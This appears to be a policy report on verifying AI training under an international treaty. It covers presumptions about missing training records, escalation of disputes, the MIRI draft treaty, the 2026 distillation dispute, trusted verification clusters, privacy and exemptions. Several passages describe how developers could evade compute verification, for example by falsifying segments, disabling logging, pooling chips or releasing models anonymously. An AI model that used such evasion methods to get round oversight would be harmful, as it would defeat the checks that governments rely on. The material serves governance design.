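The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI training. Suppose inspectors know of 100,000 models, and 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, came from forbidden training. If 90 per cent of the forbidden models have no record, 1,800 are missing one. If honest developers lose 5 per cent of their records, 4,900 of the 98,000 lawful models also have none. Inspectors would find 6,700 models without records, and only about 27 per cent of those would be forbidden.

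| Forbidden models with no record | Lawful models with no record | Chance that a model with no record is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (1,800) | 5% (4,900) | 27% |
| 90% (1,800) | 0.1% (98) | 95% |
| 10% (200) | 0.1% (98) | 67% |
| 10% (200) | 5% (4,900) | 4% |

The last two rows assume that violators can usually supply a false record. The presumption then catches few of them, because 1,800 of the 2,000 forbidden models come with files that appear to be in order. It could still help by forcing violators to submit something inspectors can test. Its value would depend on how reliably re-execution and independent witnesses exposed the false records.

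The result also depends on what share of the models are forbidden. If the share were 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the 95 per cent in the second row would fall to 64 per cent.

Developers can greatly reduce innocent losses by keeping a second copy of each record. If each copy has a 3 per cent chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 per cent. Copies kept in the same building or controlled by the same faulty software would not give that protection, because they could be lost together. Independence also matters when a developer is missing ten records, since ten separate losses would be highly suspicious but a single fire could destroy all ten.

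A probability of 27 per cent is far too low to justify sanctions but more than enough to justify an inspection. An agreement can therefore change the consequences of a missing record as the evidence develops.

### Three possible rules

Under an **irrebuttable presumption**, a developer would be found in violation as soon as inspectors established that the record was missing. The developer could argue only that the record was not missing, or that the duty to keep it never applied because the model was older than the agreement. Inspectors could decide most cases themselves, since there would be little evidence to weigh. The rule would be quick to apply and hard to evade, but a developer would lose even if other evidence clearly proved the run lawful. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, the rule would condemn 4,900 lawful models while catching 1,800 forbidden ones.

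A strict rule on missing records is easier to defend as a condition for using a model than as grounds for finding a violation. An agreement could bar developers from deploying any model whose training record is missing, whatever the reason for the loss. An honest developer might then have to retrain the model, but nobody would have found the developer guilty of forbidden training.

A **rebuttable presumption** would let the developer answer with other evidence, such as surviving checkpoints, hashes from a network tap or bills from a cloud company. Suppose the bills and chip logs show that the developer had access to only 200 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. At the speed Shavit uses for that chip, those chips could have performed at most 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That would rebut an accusation of exceeding a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, even if all the training data were lost. Inspectors would still have to rule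 out the use of other chips, and the evidence would not answer an accusation of using a banned method.

A panel of technical experts accepted by both sides could judge this evidence, since neither the accused state nor its accuser is a suitable judge. The panel could examine the files on an isolated cluster. The agreement would also have to specify how much the developer must prove. Under a lenient rule, the developer would only have to offer credible evidence that the run was lawful, and the inspectors would then have to prove their case in the usual way. Under a stricter rule, the developer would have to show that the run was more likely lawful than not, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

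Treating a missing record as a **procedural violation with its own penalty** would avoid any conclusion about the training. The developer could answer the charge by finding the record or proving an excuse the agreement allows, such as a promptly reported natural disaster. A national regulator or the agreement's technical staff could decide the case, because the question is narrow and the penalty would usually be limited. But as already described, a violator may be glad to accept a limited penalty. Raising the penalty with each loss would help, as would automatically investigating the model concerned.

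Nobody knows how often honest developers lose records, so for now the safer response to a missing record is a procedural penalty and an investigation. A rebuttable presumption would be easier to justify once trials showed that such losses are rare and that developers can realistically rebut the presumption. An irrebuttable finding of forbidden training would require an error rate far lower than any trial has yet demonstrated.

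### Malfunction or evasion

Many disputes would involve a record that exists but does not match. Cankaya calls the difficulty of explaining such a mismatch the attribution problem. A hash might fail to match because the prover cheated, because a cosmic ray changed one bit, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. If provers can always blame a malfunction, the checks deter cheating much less. If the verifier treats every fault as deliberate, false accusations could quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

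If a re-executed segment disagrees with the record, the verifier can easily rule out some causes by repeating it on a second machine. If the second result matches the record, the first re-execution was at fault. If it also disagrees, the problem lies in the original run or in the files, and the verifier cannot tell whether anyone intended it by repeating the segment further.

Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system beforehand and learn which false alarms are typical. Suppose honest runs produce an average of five mismatches for every 1,000 segments checked, scattered at random. An audit of 1,000 segments from an honest run would find 15 or more mismatches only about once in 4,400 times, so that result would call for a serious explanation. It would find ten or more about once in 31 times. A developer who falsified few enough segments to stay close to the normal error rate could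 plausibly blame the hardware.

The two sides would also need to agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage, until the parties can tell whether the mismatch came from error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the procedure, and asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for suggestions.

### Escalating step by step

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. These responses could apply, for example, to a developer who cannot produce the checkpoints from two weeks of a declared run.

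The verifier would first ask the developer for clarification. The developer might reply that a storage system had failed and supply the repair records. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions useful at this stage. There, experts from both sides meet regularly and can deal with a misunderstanding before it becomes a public accusation.

If the answer was unconvincing, the verifier could open a focused investigation. Inspectors would check more of the surviving segments, examine more of the chips and interview the engineers responsible. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant remeasure its whole stock, which is slow and expensive. The risk of a similar expense also gives developers a reason to keep their records in order.

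The verifier could then ask for more intrusive checks. Compliance tests would normally reveal only whether a run passed or failed, to protect the developer's secrets. Both sides could agree to let the tests reveal more. They could also let people read the files directly, starting with the developer's own employees and, if necessary, ending with foreign inspectors who read the code.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand a **precautionary pause**, in which the developer switches off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but not one in a hidden data centre. Idling 100,000 H100 chips for two weeks would waste about $67 million of computing, at the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Baker and colleagues use. A rival could demand a pause just to slow a competitor down, so one government should not be able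 to impose it alone.

The last response is a **partial penalty**, or a full penalty applied with some probability. It is meant to deter a developer from splitting a large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. If each of ten incidents brought 30 per cent of the full penalty, the total would be three full penalties. An honest developer with unreliable equipment could accumulate the same total. That is a reason to reserve this response for patterns that equipment failures do not explain well.

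These steps can reduce the uncertainty, but they do not guarantee the clear ending that Cankaya wants. If nobody kept another copy of the two weeks of checkpoints, no inspection will recover them. The agreement still needs a rule for cases that the investigation leaves unresolved, and the choice between a presumption and a procedural penalty matters most in those cases.

### What the MIRI draft would do

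The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on advance permission. Before every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to report the code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and could order a pause if the monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

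A developer who withheld data at the start could therefore be refused permission to train, without any finding of guilt. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist, and none of its articles treats a lost record as proof of a forbidden run.

It does contain two strict default rules for hardware, neither of which requires anyone to infer what the chips had been doing. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that AI chips are not being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. An owner who secretly scrapped 1,000 chips would still have to account for all of them, so owners have a strong reason to destroy chips only under supervision.

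Clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. They set the reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. But MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, and a researcher there could cross the threshold without knowing about the rule. Innocent failures to declare would therefore probably be more common near that threshold than among the largest runs.

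A state that suspects another would notify it, and the suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. Five days may be enough to open files that a developer has already committed to, but very little time to reconstruct lost training records.

The accuser could then take the dispute to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The Council could approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but that would not stop someone inside from erasing a drive. Without commitments and copies held elsewhere, inspectors could arrive to find no record and no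 proof of what was missing.

If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend more forceful action. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. It would have difficulty filling that role in a dispute between its two founding members, because inspections and other active decisions require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

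The draft's one presumption, that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, could matter a great deal here. Article XII allows states to act against activities with that aim if they have credible evidence, and the permitted measures include cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. Under the presumption, a state with good evidence of a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to prove the run's purpose separately.

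Adding a presumption based on missing records would therefore be dangerous. Inspectors could presume from a lost file that a run had exceeded the limit, and then assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence. The case for an attack would then rest on two assumptions instead of evidence. Any presumption about records in such a treaty should stop well short of triggering Article XII.

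### A model file with no known owner

Suppose inspectors find a powerful model on a public file-sharing site. Nobody admits to training it, and its hash matches no declaration and no entry in any state's baseline list.

A rule that presumes a violation when records are missing must specify who is presumed to have committed it. As Shavit notes, people can copy a model's weights undetectably and run the copies on consumer hardware. The person who uploaded the file may have stolen or downloaded it, and the country hosting the server may have no connection with the training. If possession triggered an irrebuttable presumption, a government could incriminate a rival by planting a file on one of the rival's servers. A rebuttable presumption would be little better for someone who had only a copy, because that person would never have had the training record needed to rebut it.

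Inspectors also cannot identify the developer from the missing record. Suppose 20 companies have enough chips to have trained the model, and inspectors initially consider each equally likely to have done so, at 5 per cent. None of the 20 has produced a matching record, so its absence does not make any company more likely than the others, and each company's probability remains at 5 per cent.

Inspectors would first need to establish whether the agreement covers the model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The file could be an altered copy of one of these. If someone had trained the copy only a little further, its weights should be much closer to the original's than an independently trained model's would be. Inspectors could compare the file with known models, although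 a developer could make the resemblance harder to see by rearranging the network.

If the model appeared to be new, the file would still be a useful lead. Shavit suggests chips could also log snapshots of weights when they run a finished model. Inspectors could hash slices of the anonymous file and search the chip logs for the same values. A match would show that a particular owner's chips had held the model, and inspectors could then reasonably ask that owner for a training record or an explanation of where the file came from. The search would fail if the owner had stored the weights in a different number format or used chips without logging.

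Until such a link emerged, the appropriate response would be to investigate without naming a suspect. States could also agree to report any unknown model they found. The MIRI draft similarly requires a state that discovers a training run above the limits to report it and, if it is still under way, to halt it.

### The dispute over distillation

One dispute in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models over 16 million prompts (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In April, the White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*).

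On 8 September, the FBI and two other US security agencies made the accusation in more detail in a joint advisory. It named the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the six companies had together obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). They also said that the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, that it broke the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses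 top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The advisory itself states that distillation can be a legitimate research method (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

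Much of the publicly described evidence comes from the American side of the exchange. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. Account and traffic logs can show that someone collected a model's answers and, if investigators can trace the accounts, who it was, but not which answers a developer later used for training. In July, before the advisory, researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model was made by distillation (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

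The absence of a shared training record adds almost nothing to the American case. No agreement required the Chinese companies to commit to their data or show it to the United States, so both innocent and guilty companies would probably lack such a record. Suppose 98 per cent of companies that distilled American models had no record, and neither did 95 per cent of companies that had not distilled them. An observer who initially thought a company was 50 per cent likely to be guilty would raise that estimate to only 50.8 per cent after learning that it had no record. Presuming a violation on these grounds would also count against any American company that Beijing accused, if it had no committed record either.

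Committed records would make a future dispute much easier to investigate. The American company could supply a sample of the answers it had sent to suspicious accounts, and experts could search for them in the Chinese developer's committed data on an isolated cluster. A few matches would prove little, because people post chatbot answers on public websites. Thousands of long matches with answers sent only to those accounts would be strong evidence. Finding no matches would help the developer, but someone could still have rewritten the answers before training.

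If the developer had agreed to keep these records and then could not produce them, the traffic logs would give inspectors a specific reason to demand an explanation. A rebuttable presumption that the developer had trained on the answers would be easier to defend here than one based on the missing record alone. The parties would still have to agree on which kinds of distillation to forbid, since an accurate record of a permitted technique would not prove a violation.

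They would also need to choose the reporting threshold carefully. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The MIRI draft requires reports starting at 10²² FLOP, so if this training counted as a separate run, the developer could comply without a declaration.

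## What record-keeping costs in confidentiality and legitimate research

A complete training record includes the data, code, settings and weights, which are almost everything a competitor would need to copy the model. It may also contain other people's confidential information, such as medical notes in the training data. A developer who keeps such a record for inspectors has to worry about what the inspectors will learn from it and whether someone will steal it. Keeping records also takes work, and it may take more for researchers who run thousands of small experiments than for a company with one enormous run.

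### What each stage reveals

| Stage | What the verifier learns | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The hashes, when they arrived and roughly how many files they cover | Anyone who sees the published hashes learns the same |
| Storage | Nothing, because the developer keeps the files | A thief or dishonest employee could copy the whole record |
| Challenge | Whether the developer can produce the requested files | The developer finds out which parts of the run interest the verifier |
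| Examination | An agreed answer, such as "passed" or "failed" | The developer may find out how the verifier's tests work |

A bare hash of an easily guessed value, such as a learning rate, reveals that value. If there are 1,000 plausible values, a rival can try them all on a laptop in a fraction of a second. Including a second setting with 50 plausible values in the hash raises the number of trials to only 50,000.

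A secret random value in the file stops a rival from finding the learning rate by testing guesses against the file's commitment. If the value is 128 bits long, the rival has to try each learning rate with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 10¹⁹ years for each learning rate. The developer has to keep the value, because the file will not match its commitment without it.

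Each file in a Merkle tree needs its own random value. In the earlier example with four files, the developer opened checkpoint C by showing C and the hash of log D. If D were a short log with predictable contents and no random value, the inspector could work out D as well.

A sorted list of hashes could help a developer prove it had not trained on a book. But if each hash used a separate random value, an outside expert could not calculate where the book's hash belonged in the list. The developer could instead use one secret value for the whole list and share it only with the expert.

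Adding random values before hashing does not hide the number, timing or size of training runs. If proving that a file belongs to a hash tree takes 20 extra hashes, the tree probably holds between half a million and a million files. If a developer publishes a hash for each hourly checkpoint, a rival can see when the run started, how long it lasted and whether it ended early. To hide this, the developer could publish one hash every day, whether or not it was training, and pad each tree with empty files. But a verifier who received a declaration for every run would still know how many there were.

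Shavit notes that the developer might also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the verifier can decide what to check. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm this distance without revealing the weights, but a rival might still get clues about the training settings from the distance.

A dishonest device could also leak secrets by encoding them in the way it sends its hashes. Cankaya's network taps therefore send no timestamps, whose last digits could carry a message. The prover's own equipment also forwards the hashes in batches or at random intervals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that removes signals hidden in the timing and headers of a data centre's traffic. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

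Some records reveal information by design. Liu and Sharma want outsiders to be able to check whether a trainer used a particular piece of data, such as the questions in a test. Their system can keep the training method private. But if anyone can check for a particular text, someone with a copy of a patient's letter might be able to find out whether a hospital had trained a model on it.

### Opening records on a trusted cluster

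Unless zero-knowledge proofs become practical, someone will have to run the checks on the real files. *OVIG*'s scheme requires the provider to keep the evidence and supply the data for any replay, and it offers no data privacy during a dispute. That could be acceptable for a small commercial job, but a government is unlikely to accept it for a secret model.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides accept, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the prover supplies the files. The cluster confirms that they match, re-executes the chosen segments, runs the agreed tests and reports whether the record passed. If the record fails, the two sides begin an investigation.

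Baker and colleagues would divide control of the cluster. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so the prover could not rig the results. The prover would control the room, where it could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, check what appeared on the screens and make sure nobody left with a storage device. Cankaya relies instead on separate computers for each side, whose results must agree. Both designs resemble systems that arms-control researchers built to inspect nuclear warheads. One such system, CIVET, analysed radiation readings and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

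Even a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential information. A verifier could ask whether the learning rate was in the upper half of the plausible range, then halve the remaining range with each question. Ten answers would identify one value out of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Stealing a large model this way would be hopeless, since the 810 GB of weights in the earlier example are about 6.5 trillion bits. But Baker and colleagues warn that outputs of only a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

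The prover could ask to read the tests beforehand, but a dishonest prover could then prepare for them, so Shavit would keep some secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the prover approves a program that restricts what any test can do. For example, the program could let a secret test run the model but not read individual weights.

The cluster also needs suitable chips. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip, but thinks it may be difficult to keep them compatible with developers' machines. An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself. At that rate, emulation would be practical only for very small checks.

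Cankaya leaves several physical problems open, including how to install each side's equipment, power it and feed it data without creating a hidden channel. Putting a cluster in every data centre would keep secrets on site but give spies more places to attack. A single shared cluster would be easier to guard, but developers would have to send their most sensitive files there. A verifier's device could also be designed to leak one bit by failing, so the two sides would have to agree on how many unexplained failures to tolerate.

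Leaks would be much less tolerable in the cluster that holds the verifier's computers than in the data centre itself. A prover who could smuggle only a little data past the network taps would gain little from a secret training run. But the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and customer data directly, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The whole installation might fit in three server racks, which would make it practical to guard very closely.

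*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews verification methods and rates this way of proving how a model was trained as still requiring research and development. Until someone has built such a cluster and let skilled attackers test it, developers have good reason to doubt that their files would be safe there.

### Keeping data for inspectors or deleting it for privacy

A developer can commit to its data by recording only a hash, but it must keep the data itself if the computation is to be re-run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storing the data could conflict with privacy rules or customers' wishes, even if no inspector ever looks at it. Some AI companies already let customers choose to have none of their prompts kept. Developers often keep training data anyway, to reuse it or find faults, but they have less reason to keep prompts.

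Keeping training records can conflict with privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Article 17 lets people demand its erasure in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. There are exceptions, including one for data an organisation needs to meet an obligation under EU or national law.

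Developers would have a much stronger basis for keeping personal data if EU or national law turned an agreement between governments into a specific duty with a time limit. A private promise to inspectors would not create such a legal duty. Health data would need further justification, and the GDPR's restrictions on sending personal data abroad could complicate an inspection by another country.

If a developer has to delete a document, it can keep the document's hash, and the Merkle tree will still match the published commitment. But nobody can then exactly repeat the segment that used the document. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer deletes 2,000 documents, each used once and scattered at random, only about 135 segments would still be complete on average. A segment missing one document might still pass an approximate check.

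Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would limit the damage, because the same deletions would affect at most 2 per cent of them. But storing 100,000 checkpoints of 5 TB each would cost $22.5 million at the drive price Baker and colleagues use, compared with $225,000 for 1,000. A dishonest developer could also arrange deletion requests for documents in the segments it wanted to hide, so the verifier would need evidence that the requests were genuine.

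Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the conflict, and an agreement could combine them. The simplest is to encrypt the data and keep it in a secure building in its owner's country. This reduces the risk of theft and may avoid sending data abroad, but that country's government could later refuse to let inspectors in. Another is to let the data's owners keep it and submit it when asked. A hospital could then hold its own patients' records, although the developer would be in trouble if the hospital lost them.

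A short retention period, perhaps a few days, would suit data that nobody had questioned. But inspectors who found a suspicious model six months later would have nothing to examine. They would also lose the chance to check old records with better software, which is one of the main attractions of Cankaya's design.

The developer could also keep only a random sample of files, provided it cannot influence which ones are chosen. If the rule were to keep every file whose hash ends in 00, a developer with a forbidden file that met this condition could change a comma, get a different hash and leave the file out of the sample. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer send the hashes first, and that the verifier then choose among them without seeing the files. The developer would keep the chosen files and could delete the rest.

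The fifth option would exempt people and firms that own small amounts of the data a model processes in use, such as prompts. They would confirm that their data complied with the rules, and nobody would check further. A violator could try to hide a large operation behind thousands of fake small customers. Anthropic's allegation that three companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests this threat is realistic.

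Baker and colleagues propose checking the identities of a sample of small customers. If 1 per cent of the accounts were fake, checking 230 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. A company could also free computing power for undeclared work by answering small customers with a smaller model than it claimed, and they might not notice.

Money is a minor obstacle to record-keeping. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it with a large model.

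### Why small experiments need records too

Under Shavit's scheme, the owner needs a training record for every run that left a snapshot on an inspected chip, because a snapshot from a student's afternoon experiment looks the same as one from a huge run.

A university laboratory might run 5,000 experiments a year, each on one Nvidia H100 chip for two hours. Each experiment would use about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/1,400 of the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires a report. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, the experiments would produce about 42 snapshots a year. The laboratory could not predict which experiments would be captured, so it would have to record all 5,000 from the start. It could delete most of the records afterwards if the agreement required it only to explain the snapshots.

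If the laboratory lost 5 per cent of its records, about two snapshots a year would have no explanation. Under a strict presumption, an inspector who sampled a chip with one of these snapshots would have to treat a two-hour experiment as a possible violation.

Exploratory research produces untidy records. A researcher may stop a run halfway, change a setting and continue, or delete a failed attempt to make room for the next. Shavit acknowledges that making training repeatable is a considerable technical challenge, especially when two models learn from each other or when the rewards come from a model that is itself being trained. A researcher working on a new method may not know in advance which details someone would need to repeat it.

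Shavit expected the scheme's running costs to grow with the amount of computing a developer uses, which would favour small laboratories. Those costs include pauses, storage and re-execution, but not staff time, which depends more on the number of experiments. Ten minutes of paperwork for each of the laboratory's 5,000 experiments would take about 830 hours a year, or roughly half of one person's job. Storing ten 1 GB checkpoints from each experiment would require 50 TB of drives, which would cost only about $2,250.

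These figures are illustrative, and a trial could replace them with real ones. Liu and Sharma cite several papers by researchers who find published machine-learning results hard to trust or repeat. These papers suggest that ordinary research records are often inadequate, but they do not show how often laboratories have lost the checkpoints or data that an inspector would need. In a trial, laboratories could try to reproduce a random selection of their own runs from the previous year and count the failures.

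### Models built from other models

Many developers start with a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, often for a particular task. If the original developer released the weights but not the data or checkpoints, the fine-tuner can record only the final part of the model's training.

A fine-tuning run starts from trained weights, so it would break Shavit's rule that every run must start from reproducible random weights, even if the fine-tuner kept perfect records. To allow fine-tuning, an agreement would need to accept the hash of a known model as a legitimate starting point.

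Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, so a weight of 2 in one and 6 in the other becomes 4. This takes almost no computing, and an inspector with both originals can repeat it exactly. But if three models each took 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, merging them produces a model that depends on 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, although no single run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters would have to decide whether to add the amounts together.

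Gaps also accumulate as people build on each other's work. If each original model had a 5 per cent chance of lacking a record, independently of the others, a model with eight such ancestors would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one gap. The person who made the latest version would often have no way to fill it.

Inherited records would reduce the record-keeping required to fine-tune an existing model. The fine-tuner would cite the original model's hash and either its training record or its entry in a baseline declaration, and would keep records only of the new work. A university could then build on an old open-weight model without reconstructing that model's training history.

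A developer could evade the rules by training a forbidden model in secret, releasing it anonymously and then pretending to have found it as a starting point for new work. Accepting only starting models that appeared on a dated public list would stop this, but would also exclude honest work based on unlisted models. Inspectors could allow such work on a small scale while they investigated where the unlisted model came from.

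### Exemptions and their loopholes

A compute threshold would exempt most researchers from keeping records. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. They point out that 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a threshold of a few dozen chips would extend inspections to the market for home computers.

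Even with a threshold, an inspector who finds an unexplained snapshot still has to establish that the run behind it was small. For some laboratories, counting their chips would be enough. Thirty H100s running continuously for a year can perform about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so their owner could not have exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ in that time. But 40 such laboratories could pool their chips and reach the limit in less than ten days.

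A violator could also exceed the threshold in total while staying under it in each place. For example, someone might use 60 per cent of the permitted amount on known chips without declaring it, and another 60 per cent in a hidden building. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each kind of check, which would catch this but subject a larger number of honest users to inspection.

Shavit would like to exempt some chips from logging, so that teaching and small-scale research can avoid the paperwork. But if an owner of 100,000 H100s could exempt 5 per cent of them, those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days.

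Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they could not be used together to train a large model, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm the restriction. Baker and colleagues note that methods for spreading training over many small clusters are increasingly successful, which could make slow connections less of a barrier. Exempting whole universities, with a low limit on the number of chips, would be safer than exempting a share of every owner's chips.

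Automatic logging would remove most of the work of keeping records, though developers would still have to keep them. Liu and Sharma's recording software works with different researchers' code. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that splits the numbers it records into chunks and hashes them in parallel on the AI chips, so that hashing does not delay training. Tools like these could make good records the default.

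Automatic logging software records only the runs that use it. A dishonest developer could log every harmless experiment and turn logging off for a forbidden one, so inspectors would still need chip snapshots or network taps to detect the unlogged run. Automatic logging therefore does more to prevent accidental loss of records than to catch deliberate violations.

A **grace period** would give developers time to install the tools and learn from mistakes, but also to rush through training that would soon be illegal. In six months, 100,000 H100s could perform enough operations for about 1,580 runs at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement could mostly close this loophole by applying the compute limit immediately and suspending only the penalties for poor records. Developers would also have to update their baseline declarations at the end of the period to cover models trained during it.

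The most promising combination for small laboratories is automatic logging, a low cap on the number of chips, and lenient treatment of isolated gaps. This would miss some small violations, including harmful fine-tuning that needs little compute. Shavit accepts that limit, considering it ethically unacceptable to police people's use of their own computers.

### Limits on the verifier's power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A network tap could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. They recommend simple, open designs that are the same for every country. Each side should be free to take apart a random sample of the devices, and the prover should be able to physically limit how much data a device can send.

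Inspectors could abuse their access. Cankaya suggests using teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews with a developer's staff to a narrow list of agreed topics, and they advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could misuse them.

The risk is greater if the verifier can stop training as well as check it. Some proposals would have chips slow down unless they regularly received permission to continue, so a hostile verifier could cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding permission. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which a known group of the prover's own chips would issue the permissions. The verifier could see the permissions but not block them. The prover would need backups in secure places in case someone sabotaged those chips.

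*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes systems in which a large run starts only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. This prevents one government from approving its own run in secret, but it also lets any one party block everyone else's runs. If only three of five signatures were required, no single party could block a run, but three allies could still approve their own runs and refuse their rivals'.

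Record-keeping could also strengthen the largest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue than a start-up can. But Shavit sees a benefit in monitoring, which would make powerful companies answer to the public for what they train. Which effect is stronger would depend largely on how well the exemptions protect small developers.

Shavit also argues that the scheme respects national sovereignty because it works only with the prover's continuing consent. A state could withdraw if it thought the verifier was abusing its access, but a company or university inside that state could not, because its own government could compel it to hand over its records. Domestic law would therefore need to let developers challenge an inspection before an independent court, and forbid officials from using training records for anything other than the inspection.
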